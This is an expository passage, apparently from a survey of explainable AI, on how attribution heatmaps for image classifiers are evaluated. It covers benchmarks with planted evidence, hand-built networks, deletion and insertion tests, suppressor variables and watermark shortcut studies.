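The choice of score can reverse a ranking even when the images and the classifier stay the same. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared six methods on the silhouettes. One of their scores adds up the overlap between the heatmap and the true importance. LIME came last on it with 0.29, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients tied for first with 0.38. Another score measures how well a heatmap separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and guessing would get 0.5. LIME came first on that score with 0.93, and Integrated Gradients got 0.51. LIME's patches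 follow the outline of the bird, so it easily separates the bird from the background, but it doesn't divide the importance correctly among the bird's parts. The lead of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on the first score means little, because the standard deviation between images was larger than the average.

Nearly all of these results come from convolutional networks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* also includes Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, but it reports the planted-shape results for its four networks together. It gives separate figures for each network only on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a composite score that needs no mask. On that score, DeepLIFT fell from 0.54 with the convolutional network VGG-11 to 0.07 with Swin-Tiny, and Integrated Gradients fell from 0.44 to 0.17. Score-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, rose from 0.24 to 0.41. The score doesn't measure agreement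 with ground truth, but these changes suggest that a ranking obtained on convolutional networks may not hold for transformers.

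## Classifiers whose use of the image is known

High accuracy on planted evidence shows that a classifier uses some of it, but not which part. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on two images ignored half of the shapes they had planted. To know which region a classifier uses, experimenters have to control the classifier as well as the images. They can cut its connections to part of the image, set its weights by hand, or train it so that they can trust how its output changes when they remove parts of the image.

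### Four photographs in a grid

The grid pointing game uses an ordinary trained network. The experimenter tiles photographs of different classes into one large image, usually two by two, and makes a heatmap for the class of one tile. The map's result is the share of its positive score that falls on that tile:

L = positive score in the tile / positive score in the whole grid

This is mass accuracy with a tile as the mask. A perfect map gets 1, and a uniform map over four tiles gets 0.25. Nobody has to outline any objects, and a map that marks the grass behind a cow is not penalized, because the grass is in the cow's tile. The experimenter picks photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, hoping that all the evidence for each class is in its own tile.

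That hope can fail. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows this with two breeds of dog in opposite corners of a grid. The network recognises each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of the second dog also raise the logit for the first dog's class, because the network combines evidence from every position into one logit per class. A heatmap that marks both dogs may therefore be faithful, but the grid pointing game counts the marks on the second dog as a mistake.

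### Cutting off the other tiles

Rao and colleagues remove this doubt with a setting they call DiFull ("fully disconnected"). They run each tile through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own final classifier. Nothing outside a tile can then affect its logit, so when a method explains that logit, any score it gives to another tile is an error, whatever the network has learned. To make the test harder, they put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. If both show butterflies, a method that marks everything resembling a butterfly will mark both, although only one can affect the logit being explained.

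A less artificial version, DiPart, keeps the separate final classifiers but runs the convolutional layers over the whole grid, so pixels just across a tile's border can still have some influence. The two versions gave very similar results.

Rao and colleagues also compared the methods at the same depth. Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer and explains only the layers after it, which is easier than tracing a prediction back to the pixels. Any method can do the same if the experimenter treats the lower layers as preprocessing. The table gives the results for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. The score expected by chance is 0.25.

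| | Ordinary grid, from the pixels | Ordinary grid, from the last layer | DiFull, from the pixels | DiFull, from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Near chance | High | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Near chance | Noisy, little better than chance | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Below 0.25 | High | Very poor | Marks both copies of the class |
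| Occlusion | Good for about half the grids | High | Near 1 | Slightly lower |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

On the ordinary grid, Grad-CAM's usual advantage over Integrated Gradients and gradient × input nearly disappears when all three are applied at the last layer. Noise partly explains the weaker results at the pixel level. When Rao and colleagues heavily blurred the pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps for VGG-11, those maps did better than Grad-CAM's last-layer maps.

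Grad-CAM fails in DiFull because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. Suppose one feature map responds to butterflies, and is 1 in the top left and bottom right tiles and 0 in the others. The gradient of the top left logit is 1 in the top left tile and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages this gradient to get ¼ and multiplies the whole feature map by that number. Both butterflies score ¼, so L is 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the feature map cell by cell gives the top left butterfly 1 and the bottom right one 0, so L is 1. Layer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging, doesn't have this problem.

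RISE fails for a different reason. Its scores are average outputs, so even a pixel with no influence gets a positive score, like the fourth pixel with weight zero in the three-pixel example. Counting this constant positive score as attribution explains some of RISE's poor result. The rest is noise, because a disconnected pixel scores higher if the random masks that kept it also happened to keep the right tile.

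Passing DiFull is weak evidence that an explanation method is accurate. The gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by definition, so gradient methods pass automatically. Even Guided Backpropagation passes, although its maps barely change with the class. The test also doesn't measure whether the scores inside the correct tile are right, so random noise confined to that tile would get a perfect result.

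A larger follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found the same pattern in seven convolutional networks. It also tested LRP, which did well on the ordinary grid at every depth, but only with rules that strongly favour positive contributions. Rao and colleagues could rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that LRP gave high scores to pixels with no influence.

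### Counting colours with hand-set weights

DiFull shows which tiles can't matter. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues built networks without training so that the importance of every pixel would be known. Their main network classifies an image by its most common colour. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, RGB (20, 20, 20). The network checks the colour of every pixel, counts the pixels of each colour and uses the counts as logits.

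The colour detector consists of ordinary ReLU neurons. RGB values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the basic component tests whether a value x is greater than i:

G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

This is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Two of these make a test for whether x equals N:

E(x, N) = ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N))

The detector for a colour (R, G, B) adds up three such tests, one for each channel of the pixel (r, g, b), and subtracts 2:

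C = ReLU(E(r, R) + E(g, G) + E(b, B) − 2)

The detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) checks a pixel of exactly that color as follows. The pixel's green value, 127, is greater than 126 but not greater than 127, so the test for green gives 1 − 0 = 1. The tests for red and blue also give 1, so the detector outputs 3 − 2 = 1 and the count for orange goes up by one. If the green value were 128, it would be greater than both 126 and 127, so the test for green would give 1 − 1 = 0 and the detector would output 2 − 2 = 0.

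In this design, adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, and every coloured pixel has an equal effect. Zhang and colleagues call these properties sensitivity and symmetry. The correct map therefore gives 1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other colours, which count against it, and 0 to the background.

The equal weights are exact for the logits but not for the probabilities. If one losing colour has ten fewer pixels than another, an extra pixel of the rarer colour lowers the winner's probability about 22,000 times less than an extra pixel of the other. A faithful map of the probability could therefore miss most of the negative mask, but it shouldn't get the signs wrong.

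Zhang and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, and counted 0.5 or more as a pass.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | With the true background as reference input | With black |
| Occlusion | With the true background as replacement | With black |
| LIME | With patches from SAM or Quickshift | With patches from Felzenszwalb's method |
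| DeepSHAP | When they ignored the signs | On positive or negative pixels alone |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, extremal perturbation | On positive pixels, with a blurred mask | – |

SAM, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb's method each divide an image into patches. IBA restricts the information that can pass through a hidden layer. DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values, found the coloured pixels but often mixed up evidence for and against the winning class.

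Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed or failed depending on whether they used black or (20, 20, 20), although the two colours look almost the same to a person. The choice mattered because Zhang and colleagues gave the network extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour, including black, and feed into the counts through random connections. These channels imitate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. Another hand-built network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. On that network, Integrated Gradients with a black reference input was nearly perfect, as were LRP and DeepSHAP.

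### Removing a beak

Interventions on test images can be reliable for an ordinarily trained network if its training images prepare it for them. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. In half of the training images, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, and accepted every species that matched the remaining parts as a correct label. Because the network was trained on birds with missing parts, they could remove one part at a time from a test image and treat the drop in the logit as that part's importance.

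Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method. In one test, they added up the heatmap's scores within each part and compared the resulting ranking of the parts with the ranking by measured importance. The table below shows their results converted to rank correlations, so 0 means no relation. In another test, they made maps for two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the image, and checked whether each map favoured the right parts. Guessing would score 0.5.

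| | Ranking parts: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Separating species: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
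| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.52 | – | – | – |
| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.48 | – | – | 0.95 |

LIME on the same three networks accounts for another three combinations. Hesse and colleagues used it only to mark patches as important or unimportant, so there is no ranking to test. On a separate measure of whether a method finds the parts that matter and leaves out the rest, LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91, about the same as Integrated Gradients.

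The last four combinations use classifiers designed to be easier to explain. BagNet got a correlation of 0.52 and separated the species 99% of the time. A B-cos network got 0.38 and 89%, and a ResNet-50 without constant terms got 0.20 and 87%. ProtoPNet did worst of all, with −0.52 and 46%. Of the image patches it presented as evidence, 26.3% didn't touch any part of the bird.

Every method was weakest at ranking the parts by importance. Integrated Gradients nearly always identified which species a part was evidence for, but its ranking of the parts correlated only weakly with their importance. The results also depended heavily on the classifier. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.50 on VGG-16 and 0.10 on ResNet-50, and on the transformer it distinguished species no better than chance.

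Attention rollout got a correlation of 0.52 even though it ignores the predicted class. Part size may explain some of this. Summing the scores within a part favours large parts on any map, so if large parts such as wings also tend to matter more, even a uniform map would get a positive correlation. The 24 combinations don't include a uniform map or any other null map that could test this.

The measured importance is also approximate because, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, removing parts one at a time treats the network as if it processed each part separately. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible birds exist as species, so a network can often recognise a species without all five parts, and parts that can substitute for each other will again seem unimportant.

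### Deletion and insertion

Most researchers haven't built or prepared a network in this way, so they commonly use two tests that need no mask and work on any classifier. The deletion test starts from the original image, replaces its pixels in order from the highest heatmap score to the lowest, and records the probability of the class at each step. A good map should make the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test, which *Saliency-Bench* uses, adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

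Both tests assume that the output changes because information disappears or returns. This assumption can fail for the colour-counting network. Suppose an image has 60 orange and 50 blue pixels, and a perfect map ranks the orange ones first. If the test replaces them one at a time with the true background colour, each step lowers the orange logit by one, and after 11 steps the blue logit is higher. But if the test uses black instead, and the channels for unfamiliar colours add 3 to the orange logit for each black pixel, the orange logit rises from 60 to 82 after 11 steps, and the perfect map scores very badly.

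Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by agreement with the true mask and by the insertion and deletion tests. They report that the rank correlation between mask agreement and insertion was only 0.02 when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network and 0.42 when they didn't. For deletion, it was 0.47 and 0.61. These numbers are shaky because the mask covered only the winning colour in the first case and all the colours in the second, and because the rankings printed in the paper imply −0.36 and 0.76 for insertion, not 0.02 and 0.42. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unfamiliar colours can mislead the tests than of how much they do.

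*Back to the Baseline* examined the problem on real photographs, using more than 15 attribution methods, 11 ways of replacing pixels and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement. A linear classifier shows why. If deleting a pixel means setting it to zero, the output drops by the pixel's weight times its value, so gradient × input gives the best order. If deletion shifts every pixel by the same amount, the effect depends only on the weight, so the gradient gives the better order.

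The insertion ranking was much steadier, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still unlike anything in the training data. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly normal images. Insertion therefore largely rewards maps that quickly make a strange image look normal to the network.

No replacement in the study removed information well without also making the image strange. Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model may replace the deleted snow with more snow. The probability of "husky" then stays high, so a map that correctly marked the snow looks wrong. The paper proposes generating an "empty" image that produces almost no activity in the layer before the logits. This gave a better compromise, but each network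 needs its own empty image.

A bad replacement can hide the differences between methods, as a study of breast MRI scans shows. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to classify scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, then ran the deletion test with four replacements. Two of these, black and white, were more extreme than any value in the test scans. Another, attention masking, leaves a patch out of the transformer's computation, much as DiFull disconnects a tile. The table shows the area under the curve, where lower is better.

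| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the heatmaps did no better than a random order. All four results are close to one third, the average expected from a three-class classifier whose answer no longer depends on the scan, so a few black patches were probably enough to ruin the prediction. With attention masking, the heatmaps did clearly better than a random order.

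Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. Their table supports a weaker claim, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored best with all four replacements, and the differences between those two are well within the margin of error. The classifier was only 57% accurate. The test is still valid, because a heatmap should be faithful to a poor classifier too, but the ranking may be different for a better one.

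In the remove-and-retrain test, the experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images so that they are familiar to it, and measures how far accuracy falls. Poolpol and colleagues report that when Hooker and colleagues introduced this test, several attribution methods did about as badly as a random ranking.

The new network, however, is a different classifier. Suppose the original network recognises cows by the grass, and a faithful heatmap marks the grass. With the grass removed, the new network learns to recognise the cow instead, its accuracy stays high, and the faithful heatmap fails the test. The test therefore concerns the informative region, because it measures whether the marked pixels contain information that is missing from the rest of the image. Removed pixels can also leave a clue, such as the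 dog-shaped holes that Zhou and colleagues objected to. *FunnyBirds* avoids changing the classifier by training each network once, before anyone makes a heatmap, and testing that same network.

### Are built networks too artificial?

One objection to these experiments is that nobody uses such networks. It applies most strongly to AttributionLab. Zhang and colleagues gave one of their networks 17 layers and 675,033 parameters to resemble a conventional network, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fully behave like a trained one. A detector that responds to a green value of 127 and ignores 128 is far more abrupt than anything training is likely to produce, which may be unfair to gradient-based methods. The objection is weaker for DiFull, which changes the wiring of a trained network but keeps its learned weights, and weakest for *FunnyBirds*, whose networks are ordinary apart from their training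 images.

The usual argument for testing on simple models is that a method that fails in an easy case can't be trusted in a hard one. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) make this argument in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, using models whose output is a sum of separate terms, so that each term's value is the true contribution of its features. They tested five methods on 2,000 random formulas and on several trained models, including a convolutional network for small MNIST digits. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the computed contributions are in the right proportions. On the digits, SHAP's error was 0.049 and LIME's was 0.253. On the formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions increased. Carmichael and Scheirer see no reason to expect the methods to do better on typical networks, which have more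 interactions than these models.

Some of these errors arise because LIME and the ground truth measure different things. If a term is x² and x is 3, its contribution is 9. LIME estimates the slope near 3, which is 6, and Carmichael and Scheirer multiply that by x to get 18. They count the difference between 18 and 9 as an error, although 6 is the correct slope.

The reply is correct, since one failure disproves the claim that a method works on every network. But the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues had already ruled out such guarantees for many methods. Users want to know whether the method will fail on their own network, which depends on whether the cause of the failure is present there too.

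Grad-CAM fails in DiFull because it averages gradients that differ from place to place. In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer feeds into a simple average over all positions, so the gradients there are the same everywhere and averaging them does no harm. But if a network treats positions differently, for instance because it has learned to detect a hospital's tag in one corner of an X-ray, Grad-CAM could also mark similar lettering elsewhere that the network does not use. DeepSHAP's confusion of signs is harder to judge because nobody has established its cause. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar mixture of positive and negative scores on neighbouring pixels when they applied DeepSHAP to VGG-16 and ordinary photographs, but they had no ground truth there to show which signs were wrong.

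## Pixels that are used, informative or merely conspicuous

A classifier can use pixels unrelated to the label even if it makes no mistakes and has learned no shortcut. Most tests with planted evidence assume that an accurate classifier does not use such pixels.

### A useful pixel that carries no information

Consider an image of two pixels under changing light. Pixel 1 is on an object whose own brightness, z, is 0 or 1, and z is the label. The light adds an amount d, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the label. Pixel 2 is on the wall beside the object and registers only the light:

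x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d

Someone who sees only pixel 2 has to guess the label. With only pixel 1, they know the label when the pixel's value is 0 or 3 but have to guess when it is 1 or 2, so they are right two thirds of the time. The rule x₁ − x₂ removes the light and always gives the correct label.

Pixel 2 is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the label that helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. The model uses both pixels, but only pixel 1 is informative. The equations also appear in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which presents an attribution method called PatternLocal.

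If the object is bright and the light is at its strongest, the pixels are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Occlusion with black, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a black reference input all give scores of 3 and −2. With no added light, the pixels are 1 and 0, the output is still 1, and the scores are 1 and 0. The score of pixel 2 therefore changes with the light, even though the light affects neither the label nor the output.

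A suppressor can get the highest score. If the wall reflected only a tenth of the light, the best rule would be x₁ − 10x₂, and a gradient map would mark the wall ten times as strongly as the object. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula for these weights and a medical example, a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose a disease better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in men and women.

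Pixel 2 is uninformative only by itself. If pixel 1 is known to be 1, then a value of 0 in pixel 2 means the object is bright, and a value of 1 means it is dark. Editing pixel 2 alone always changes the output, but turning up the light raises both pixels and leaves the output unchanged, because the classifier uses pixel 2 to cancel out the effect of the light.

### What should importance mean?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP all lack it because they can give a non-zero score to a suppressor.

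They argue that these heatmaps can mislead the people who use them. A radiologist who sees a high score on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a sound model. A regulator who finds that a hiring model uses the applicant's sex may suspect discrimination, although the model may be using it to remove the effect of sex from another feature. A scientist may report a link to a disease when there is none. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that the methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which are features, such as a watermark, that are associated with the label through some outside cause. Deletion tests don't help either, because removing pixel 2 lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 67%, so a map scores higher for marking it.

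On the opposing view, a faithful map has to mark pixel 2 because the classifier uses it. Under one of the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues, if an image and its reference input differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The image (3, 2) and the reference input (3, 0) differ only in pixel 2, and their outputs are 1 and 3. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero score for pixel 2, but the association property forbids one, so no method can satisfy both.

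In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that a similar choice between two versions of the Shapley value depends on the application. The choice of definition here also depends on the application, because each definition serves a purpose that the other doesn't.

A map of the region a classifier uses helps predict when it will fail. Suppose a hospital installs a lamp that lights the object but not the wall. A dark object under the strongest light now gives pixel values of 2 and 0, and the rule outputs 2 instead of 0. Anyone relying on a map that leaves out the wall would not foresee this error. A developer who wants to discard unneeded inputs also needs to know every feature the model uses.

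A map of the informative region is better for scientific discovery and for ruling out shortcuts, since a feature unrelated to the label can't be a shortcut. But association with the label is a property of the data that anyone can measure without a classifier, so the map would include a watermark associated with the label even if the classifier had never learned to use it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a method for tabular data that never queries the model, describes its explanations as true to the data by necessity. A shortcut must be both associated with the label and used by the classifier, which is why Haufe and colleagues call association necessary but not sufficient.

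Requiring each feature to be associated with the label on its own is too strict, even as a necessary condition, when features matter only in combination. Suppose two pixels are each black or white at random, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is white. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept that judging features one at a time is not enough and propose using causal knowledge instead.

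In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. On average, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 129 is therefore expected from a diabetic who ate 10 grams or a healthy person who ate 110. A good model lowers its estimated probability of diabetes when breakfast was large, so ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score. A careless reader could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's version gives breakfast a score of zero, but it needs a diagram of what causes what, which nobody has for the pixels of a photograph.

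Haufe and colleagues make a better argument when they conclude that no single explanation can answer every user's question than when they claim that a score on a suppressor is false. Such a score correctly shows that the classifier used those pixels. It becomes an error when someone presents the heatmap as showing what distinguishes the classes, which is how many people read heatmaps.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

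XAI-TRIS, the benchmark in which an edge filter beat most attribution methods, tests how much suppressors affect heatmaps. Clark and colleagues made greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels containing tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- **Linear.** A T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other. The shape's brightness is added to the background.
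- **Multiplicative.** The shapes and positions are the same, but each shape scales the background's values instead of adding to them.
- **Moving.** The T or L can be anywhere in the image and turned in any of four directions.
- **XOR.** Both shapes are always present, and each is either added to or subtracted from the background. One class has the two shapes treated alike, and the other has them treated differently.

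Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and ImageNet photographs. The smoothed noise creates the suppressors, because a pixel just outside a tetromino has almost the same noise as the pixels just inside. A classifier can subtract one from the other to cancel the noise, as with the wall and the object.

Clark and colleagues trained up to three kinds of classifier on each of the 12 combinations and applied 16 explanation methods. The methods often did not do significantly better than null maps. In the XOR task with smoothed noise, the Laplace edge filter also beat nearly all of them. No method was best in every case. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed partly to avoid marking suppressors, did best in the XOR task, where both shapes are always in the same places. They did worse when the shapes moved.

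Most methods scored lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. The comparison is confounded because, in every task except XOR, they also changed the strength of the shapes to keep the task solvable. In the moving task, for instance, the shape made up 57.5% of the mixture with independent noise and 37.5% with smoothed noise.

The accuracy figures in XAI-TRIS are better evidence that the classifiers use suppressors. In the linear task, a linear classifier was 89.7% accurate with independent noise. With smoothed noise it reached 100%, although the shape was a third weaker, probably because it could estimate the noise from the surrounding pixels and subtract it. If so, it was using those pixels, and a heatmap that marked them was faithful to the classifier. Some of the errors that XAI-TRIS counts would then be errors only about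 which pixels are informative.

The XOR task also doesn't fit the benchmark's own definition. Clark and colleagues say that its mask matches the set of pixels associated with the label. But a pixel in the T is brightened in half of the images of each class and darkened in the other half, so by itself it has no association with the label. Marking the tetrominoes still makes sense, because together they determine the class.

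The edge filter succeeds because smoothed noise has no sharp edges, which makes the outline of a tetromino the sharpest thing in the image. This is a simpler explanation than suppressors. An attribution method could also score well by marking whatever stands out.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps follow what a network has learned or what is conspicuous in the image. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark consisting of a logo and some text. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of the collection:

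- **Tied to the class.** The watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Unrelated to the class.** It is on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- **Absent.** No training image has it.

Testing every network on all three versions showed whether it had learned the shortcut. The table gives the AUC.

| Watermark in training | Tested with it tied to the class | Tested with it unrelated | Tested without it |
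|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark, since their AUC fell sharply once it no longer predicted the class. Watermarks hardly affected the networks in the second row.

Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps of every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP and Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP by averaging gradients between a reference input and the image. They ignored the signs of the scores and divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A uniform map gets 1. These are the results for cats:

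| | Tied to the class in training | Unrelated | Absent | Tied, but no watermark in the test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

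Every method highlighted the watermark whenever it was present. The heatmaps scored it only slightly higher for networks that relied on it than for networks trained to ignore it, and they scored it highest for networks trained on images without watermarks. The edge filter scored it about as high as most of the methods did.

Clark and colleagues measured these effects with R², the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied to the class or unrelated to it accounted for 2% or 3%. Results were similar when the watermark was in a random position instead of a fixed one.

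The last column of the table is another bad sign for the maps. When the watermark is always in the same place, its absence suggests a cat, so a network that relies on the watermark should also use that area in photographs without one. In those photographs, the area's score was barely above average.

The high scores in the "absent" column are partly warranted. Those networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85 when watermarks appeared in the test images, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a faithful map should mark it to some extent. The important comparison is between the first two columns, but even there the study doesn't measure how much the watermark changed each network's output on each photograph, and a network that had learned to cancel the watermark would still be using its pixels. Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance directly and got a similar result with text tags.

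Training affected the scores even where R² was low. Every method gave the watermark a higher average score when it had been tied to the class. For the αβ rule, adding the watermark to a cat image raised the area's score by 1.10 in networks that relied on it and by 0.79 in networks that had learned it was irrelevant. A researcher could detect that difference by comparing many networks of both kinds, but not from one network and one heatmap, because photographs vary too much.

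### Brightness and edges

"Conspicuous" can mean bright or sharp-edged, and Clark and colleagues separated the two by reversing the encoding of the images, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the lightest. The photographs looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but the heatmaps changed. With Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, pixels in the watermark's area now scored lower when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The same was true of Integrated Gradients, except on networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible difference. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave higher scores when the watermark was present, as an edge filter does.

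The first three methods probably reacted to the numbers that encode brightness. Kindermans and colleagues found the same weakness when they shifted the pixel values of handwritten digits. A pale watermark has high values under the usual encoding and values near zero under the reversed one. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, a different reference input might reduce the problem.

In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole photographs. They took 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and gave the networks the hue, lightness and saturation of each pixel. In the first version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the second, they darkened a quarter and brightened a quarter of each class, and in the third they left both classes unchanged. Networks trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but only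 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class, an even larger fall than with the watermark.

This test measured the share of the total score that went to lightness rather than to hue or saturation. In the first version, darkness indicates an animal as reliably as brightness indicates a vehicle, so both should raise that share. For every method except Deconvolution, brighter photographs raised it and darker ones lowered it, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution gave lightness a slightly higher share in both dark and bright photographs, and only when brightness was tied to the class. It therefore showed the right pattern here, even though its maps were nearly identical for every class in Kavak and Wachinger's tests, so passing one check is little evidence that a method will pass another.

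### What the absolute values hide

Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps depend on low-level properties of the image "largely independent of the actual model". Their measurements don't establish this, because they discarded the signs before averaging. Suppose a watermark has four pixels, and these are their scores for "dog" in two networks:

| | Scores | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
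| Network that relies on the watermark | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Network that cancels it out | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 0 | 6 |

The watermark raises the logit for "dog" by 6 in the first network, while its effects cancel in the second. The measure in the study gives both networks the same result. With a complete method such as Integrated Gradients, adding up the signed scores would show the difference. Keeping the signs also changed the result for Integrated Gradients when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

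It isn't yet known whether real networks behave like these two, but Clark and colleagues could find out by repeating their analysis with signed scores. Adding other methods would also help, since their five don't include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which passed the randomisation tests, or any method that covers parts of the image. They acknowledge that they tested one basic network design in each study and kept the default settings. There appears to be no published reply to the study.

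None of this makes the usual way of reading heatmaps reliable. Software commonly shows the size of the scores without their signs, so a viewer would see a bright watermark for all three kinds of network.

### The horse watermark

The best-known success of heatmaps also involves a watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patterns of light and dark in each part of the image and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

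LRP maps of the same photograph looked very different. The network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs turned out to have such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's body language.)

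Clark and colleagues suggest that findings like this may arise more because the tag is conspicuous than because LRP can reveal what a model has learned. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the effect of the tag directly. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These tests are convincing evidence that this classifier relied on the tag, even if the heatmap highlighted it only by chance.

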